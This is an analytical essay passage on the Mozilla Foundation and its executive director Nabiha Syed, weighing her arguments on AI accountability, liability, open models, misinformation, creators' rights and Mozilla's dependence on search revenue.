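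Participants wrote warmly about the festival. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sent four staff members. In *EFF's Reflections from MozFest 2026*, Collings, York and colleagues (2026) wrote that their field seems to be finding a balance between dealing with AI as it is and imagining a fairer digital future. Belshaw (2026) wrote in *What I learned at MozFest 2026* that the best part was the conversations in the corridors. According to *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026), the Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism, planned to use the festival to introduce nine new reporters to earlier members of its AI accountability fellowship. The festival seems to work well as a meeting place, at least for people who already share its outlook.

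### The New York posters

In September 2026 the Foundation put up posters in New York that contrasted Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos with little-known Mozilla fellows. The News International's *Mozilla calls out Zuckerberg, Musk in new NYC ad campaign* (2026) describes a poster that mocks Meta's camera glasses, which some wearers have used to harass strangers. Another features Rose Njeri Tunguru, a fellow who is building infrastructure to let Kenyans check election results themselves. The posters went up near the United Nations during its General Assembly and in neighbourhoods where many tech workers live, and the Foundation hired influencers to film them.

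Bhorat said the aim was to "poke a hole in the mythology" that innovation happens in only one way. The posters are a kind of advocacy, and they name their targets more bluntly than a policy paper would. But the older campaigns had specific goals, such as getting the French plan for browsers withdrawn. The posters are meant to change whom people admire, which is much harder to measure. Attention from passers-by or on social media would not be enough to show that they had worked.

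### Mozilla Studio and Syed's title

In November 2026 the Foundation advertised for a head of a new unit, Mozilla Studio, at a salary of $284,000 to $431,000. According to Jobmeerkat's summary of the advertisement, *VP, Mozilla Studio* (2026), the Studio will help public interest technology grow from prototypes into financially sustainable tools that people adopt. This is nearly the same purpose as the incubator's. The new head will take over existing projects, including AI ones, and decide which to back, extend or stop. They will also set milestones for adoption and impact and report the evidence to the board and funders. If the Foundation publishes that evidence, it will be much easier to judge whether funding builders works.

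According to the same advertisement, the Studio reports to "the CEO", who is not named. Syed's usual title is executive director, which the Foundation still used on its homepage while selling early tickets for the October 2026 festival. "CEO" might be a new title for Syed, a new post or loose wording, and the job site extracts its details automatically. Executive director remains the best-supported title for Syed as of December 2026.

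## What does Syed argue about AI accountability, journalism and power?

Syed thinks developers should build protections into AI before they release it, because lawyers and reporters usually get involved only after the harm is done. She has made this argument mostly in conversation, so some of her positions are imprecise. Computer Says Maybe released a long interview with her, *Unlearning in the AI Era w/ Nabiha Syed at Mozilla Foundation*, on October 31, 2025, and an interview with MIT Solve followed in 2026. Her legal writing from 2017 is more precise and raises some of the same concerns.

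### Acting before the harm

Syed told Computer Says Maybe that law and journalism share a weakness, because lawyers seek remedies after something bad has happened and reporters make sense of events already under way. Having worked in both fields, she wanted to influence technology while people were still designing it. She also concluded from this that if critics can show that a product harms people, its makers have not finished innovating. Well-researched criticism is then useful to builders because it describes the problem they have to solve.

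The rule removes the excuse that progress requires some harm. Taken literally, though, it would leave almost every product unfinished. Cars, for example, still kill people after a century of improvement. The rule also treats harm as a gap in the design, but endless scrolling, which Syed criticizes, works as its designers intended. Further development won't fix it while companies profit from holding people's attention.

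Syed partly concedes this. She thinks some problems need no technology, but admits she cannot say which ones. She finds therapy a hard case. She wants everyone to have good mental health care and knows that many people can't get it, but she is unsure whether a chatbot is better than nothing or makes people attached to something that isn't human.

### The release of ChatGPT

During the podcast, Alix Dunn said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told an interviewer he needed to see how society would use ChatGPT to work out how to turn it into a product. Syed had some sympathy with this. She said she had expected students to cheat on their homework but would never have guessed that people would use chatbots as therapists.

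She complained that OpenAI could have learned much more first. With its money, she would have run focus groups around the world and paid testers to attack the system, a practice called red teaming. She would also have given the system to research labs and consulted experts in other fields. She suggested that a psychologist might have foreseen that lonely people would confide in it. She even floated taking five years, and said that "restraint is also a design principle."

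The psychologist is a good example, because consulting one would have cost OpenAI very little. The five-year trial is harder to defend. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the trial would still have about a year to run. Dunn said other labs were holding back similar systems at the time, which supports the view that OpenAI had a choice. But any of those labs could have ended the wait by releasing its own system. Such restraint needs a rule that binds every company, and Syed did not say who would write or enforce it.

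Small trials also miss rare harms that appear only among millions of users. Releasing a system in stages, first to labs and then to larger groups, would partly address this. That approach is close to what Syed described, but without the five-year period.

### Toasters, seat belts and liability

In the interview with MIT Solve, Syed compared AI to toasters that used to explode in people's faces and cars that threw people through the windshield in crashes. As she tells it, a researcher's painstaking evidence led to seat belts, and product liability led to safety testing for toasters. Someone who buys a toaster today doesn't need to understand how it works, and she wants the same for people who are too busy to study AI. Mark Surman had also used seat belts to explain trustworthy AI in McKinsey's *Mozilla’s Mark Surman*, while he still ran the Foundation.

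It also complicates her first argument, because product liability is itself a remedy after the fact. An injured person sues, and the prospect of paying such claims pushes manufacturers to test earlier. The lawsuits that Syed thinks come too late can therefore prevent some of the harm she wants to avoid. AI is also harder to test than a toaster, which does one thing. Courts would have to decide which of a chatbot's countless possible answers count as defects.

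Techdirt, a technology policy site, objects that liability can backfire. After a case involving a teenager who had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, OpenAI announced plans to monitor conversations and report some users to the police. Techdirt accepts that the demands for accountability were reasonable but argues that they produced surveillance.

How much this weakens Syed's argument depends on what the law punishes. A company has a reason to read a user's messages if it is liable for failing to stop that user, but much less reason if it is liable for releasing a product without proper tests. Syed's emphasis on testing suggests she favors the second kind of liability, although she has not said so explicitly.

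### Rules, audits and children

Syed advises governments to stop thinking that they are behind. She told MIT Solve that they should not rush into bad laws before they understand the technology, and should not learn about it only from companies that stand to profit. When a system's effects are uncertain, she prefers watching it closely to banning it, so she wants systems to be open and outsiders to be able to audit them.

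Delay, however, benefits the companies. They hold most of the knowledge about closed systems, so a government that waits until it understands those systems could wait a long time. To watch them closely, it needs at least one early law requiring companies to let auditors in. Syed might well agree, since she also urges parents, teachers and artists to press for regulation, but she has not described such a law.

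Syed would not allow children who are still learning human attachment to use chatbots as a replacement for it. She argues that children need to learn that friends disagree with each other and have to apologize. She also argues that nobody fully understands the consequences yet, which seems to conflict with her claim moments later that banning something because "we don't know" is a fallacy.

The two positions can be consistent. The host, Hala Hanna, asked whether such decisions should depend on foreseeable harm, reversibility, consent or concentration of power, and Syed answered that all of them matter. A young child cannot give meaningful consent, and damage to the ability to form attachments may be hard to undo. These concerns could justify a ban for children and monitoring for adults. But Syed did not rank the four criteria, so they offer little guidance on what to do about a lonely adult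 who consents but may still be harmed.

A ban would also be hard to enforce. Platformer, a newsletter about technology companies, asked whether ChatGPT's alerts to parents about self-harm would protect children or drive them elsewhere. Children might switch to an open model, which anyone can download and run. When a companion model runs on a home computer, no company can check the user's age or alert a parent.

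Syed's support for openness conflicts most with her wish for protection when a downloadable model turns out to be dangerous. She values openness because it lets people remedy mistakes and change course. An audit can reveal a dangerous flaw, and the developer can fix it in the next version, but nobody can withdraw the copies people have already downloaded. By contrast, a manufacturer can recall a toaster, and OpenAI can change ChatGPT for everyone at once.

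Mozilla's partial answer is a framework that Surman described in August 2026 and had written with researchers and others after a 2024 meeting on openness. According to Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, openness comes in degrees. For example, a developer can publish a model's parameters but keep the training data secret. The framework also treats safety as a property of the whole system, including safeguards and moderation, rather than of the model alone.

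The point about safeguards is of limited help because anyone who downloads a model can choose which safeguards to keep. The idea that openness comes in degrees is more useful, because auditors can examine a model without its developer releasing it to everyone. Syed could therefore demand audits of all powerful systems and support free downloads only where the risk of being unable to recall a model is acceptable. Surman does not discuss recall in the post, and he and his co-authors deliberately avoided naming one correct level of openness.

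### Platforms and misinformation

Syed was already worried about automated systems when she worked at BuzzFeed. In *Real Talk About Fake News*, an essay for the Yale Law Journal Forum, Syed (2017) argued that the main American theories of free speech could not explain misinformation online. One theory treats speech as a marketplace in which truth eventually wins. It does not account for people who never meet opposing ideas, or for governments that flood a network to drown out their critics. A second theory protects each speaker's self-expression, so under it a fabricated story may not count as a problem. The third focuses on political debate and leaves out much of what people do online.

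She proposed looking at the whole system, and she picked out five features:

- Filters choose what each person sees, often by guessing what will hold their attention.
- Online communities let like-minded people decide together whom to trust.
- Amplification carries rumours from obscure message boards into mainstream news.
- Fast, easy sharing lets false stories outrun corrections.
- Advertising pays for clicks, whether or not a story is true.

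One of her examples was the murder of Seth Rich, who worked for the Democratic National Committee. Police in Washington thought it was a robbery gone wrong. A rumour linking his death to leaked emails spread through message boards and prominent Twitter accounts, and Fox News picked it up. Even reports that debunked the story made it more familiar, and people tend to believe claims they have heard before.

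This explains the spread of rumours better than the older theories do, though the part about communities is less certain. In a footnote, Syed acknowledged a study that found no support for the idea that audiences are more divided online than offline. She thought it dangerous to let platforms censor alone, since little except public outcry held them to account. She did not propose a rule, but called for a new theory that could help make automated systems answerable.

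The European Union has since begun regulating social media under its Digital Services Act, while laws in Florida and Texas that restrict content moderation have faced constitutional challenges, as Just Security noted in introducing a 2025 podcast episode. Syed cited Facebook's partnership with fact-checkers as a promising use of filters, but in January 2025 Facebook's owner, Meta, announced the end of that programme in the United States. The systems Syed described mostly ranked and spread what people wrote, but AI can now write false stories as well.

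### Newsrooms and creators

Syed thinks fear has shaped how news organizations adopt AI. She told Computer Says Maybe that executives, more than journalists, remembered how late they had noticed what the internet was doing to their business and were determined not to miss out this time. She does not object to their early experiments with AI, but she said they went on to promote it and accept it as inevitable.

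Syed would rather organizations start with their own problems than with AI tools. When a group of nonprofits came to a workshop expecting advice on AI tools, she asked them to work out where they were struggling. Some might need cleaner data or a simple spreadsheet, and others might decide not to use AI.

Syed joked that this was armchair psychology, and she named no newsroom, so her account of executives' motives is more an impression than evidence. The executives could also reply that waiting hurt them last time. Her advice works well for choosing an internal tool but helps less when the change comes from outside, as when people get their news from a chatbot and never visit the publisher's site.

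Syed wants writers, artists and others whose work ends up in training data to be paid and to have the right to refuse. In an interview with MIT Solve, she said that creators who felt robbed by scraping, the automated copying of material from websites, had told Mozilla they wanted both. Some developers also wanted data they could use with a clear conscience. The Mozilla Data Collective is her attempt to serve both groups, and she gave the example of a dataset of Mandarin speakers who stutter.

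A broad right to refuse scraping could hurt the kind of journalism Syed used to lead. The Markup's reporters collected internet service offers with programs that queried the providers' systems, and a company under investigation would want to refuse. A narrower right could cover creative work used to train AI and exempt the collection of facts for reporting or research. A law that required payment could also strengthen the large AI companies Syed worries about, because they can afford licences more easily than the small developers she wants to encourage.

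### Scale and small models

Syed says people have learned to see a few founders, such as Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, as the innovators and everyone else as their customers. She wants people to reject that idea. When the Mozilla Foundation launched its incubator in November 2025, she said companies were making decisions about algorithms, data and AI "behind closed doors". She also criticizes the belief that only growth counts as success, because manipulative design is often the quickest way to grow.

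Her alternative is product-community fit, the aim of the Foundation's incubator. Start-ups usually look for product-market fit, a product that enough customers want. Syed wants them to start with a community and keep asking it what it needs. A tool for a hundred people can succeed by this standard. Her example is a local dry cleaner, which can be a good business without trying to take over the world.

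Mozilla was already working in a similar way. Tech Brew (2024) reported in October that Mozilla's accelerator for open source AI was not necessarily looking for projects that could bring venture capital returns. The projects it chose included a language model for Swahili.

Syed also counts a code library that one volunteer carefully maintains as a success. Relying on a single volunteer can be risky if many people depend on the library. In 2024 a programmer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. Someone had spent about two years winning the trust of its overstretched volunteer maintainer. Small projects can need outside money and help even when their maintainers don't want them to grow.

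A larger objection is that small successes may leave the big companies as powerful as before. Syed answers that trust will protect the alternatives. She accepts that putting a community first can reduce revenue in the short term, but she bets that people will stay loyal as technology becomes easier to copy. But Mozilla has promoted privacy and choice for two decades, and Firefox's market share has still fallen into single digits, as Anastasia, in *Tethics & Chill [online]*, noted when announcing an event with Syed. Trust was not enough to prevent that decline, though the decline doesn't prove that trust is worthless, because other browsers had the advantage of coming already installed on people's devices.

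Syed makes a more practical case for small open models. She told MIT Solve that using ChatGPT for everything is "like using a crane to pick up a pencil". The falling cost of a given level of performance supports her argument, because work that once needed an expensive model may soon need only a cheap one.

But closed services are getting cheaper too, and the best closed models are still some months ahead of the best open ones, which are Chinese. That lead may not matter for sorting documents or translating a leaflet, but it matters much more for long or difficult work. People who run a small model themselves also usually depend on a company to train and release it. In its 2025 strategy, Mozilla listed the disappearance of open models as a threat that could make its plans obsolete.

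Small models are also relevant to AI's environmental impact. In the 2024 essay, Syed asked whether uses of AI justify that impact but gave no way to decide. Choosing the smallest model that can do a job saves energy whatever the job is, which makes much of that debate unnecessary. Total energy use will not fall, however, if cheaper AI leads people to use far more of it.

### Firefox and search money

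Syed's main example of choice built into a product is the switch that turns off AI in Firefox. But Mozilla's chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, writes in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* (2026) that Mozilla sped up the feature after users reacted angrily to his plans for AI in the browser. In the following months, about 1% of users turned AI off completely, and 3% turned off particular features.

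Enzor-DeMeo warns against concluding that people are enthusiastic about AI because few of them used the switch. He is right, since many people never change their settings. The switch is still useful to those who want it, but it is a weaker test of Mozilla's restraint, because Mozilla gave up very little when so few people used it.

In its 2025 strategy, Mozilla reported that about 85% of its revenue came from search, although it gave the figure as 80% elsewhere in the document. Much of this money comes from Google, so Mozilla campaigns against the power of a few platforms while relying largely on payments from one of them.

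Mozilla calls this a weakness and wants its other revenue, about $90 million in 2025, to grow by 20% a year, reaching about $156 million in 2028. If search income stayed level, search would still provide between 70% and 77% of the total. Mozilla also expects the search advertising market to shrink sharply, which would reduce its dependence on search by cutting its search income.

Enzor-DeMeo's other answer is to offer users more choice. In September 2026 Mozilla added a model from Mistral, a French company that releases open models, to the options in Firefox's AI panel. Downes (2026), in *Mozilla and Mistral*, quotes Enzor-DeMeo warning that a handful of companies could control "the browser, the search engine, the AI model" and the services between them. When Downes asked the panel who had written the page he was viewing, it gave the wrong answer. One wrong answer is little evidence, and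 he did not say which model he had chosen, but people will not keep using an alternative that often makes mistakes.

Syed did not directly answer the objection about search in either interview. When Dunn asked where Mozilla's money comes from, she talked about philanthropy, including wealthy people who now wonder whether they helped to create a monster. Some philanthropic money also comes from the technology industry, so it would not make the Foundation fully independent. She came closest to an answer when she said she wanted the 2025 festival to discuss how else people can pay for a free and open web if they hate advertising and the incentives it creates.
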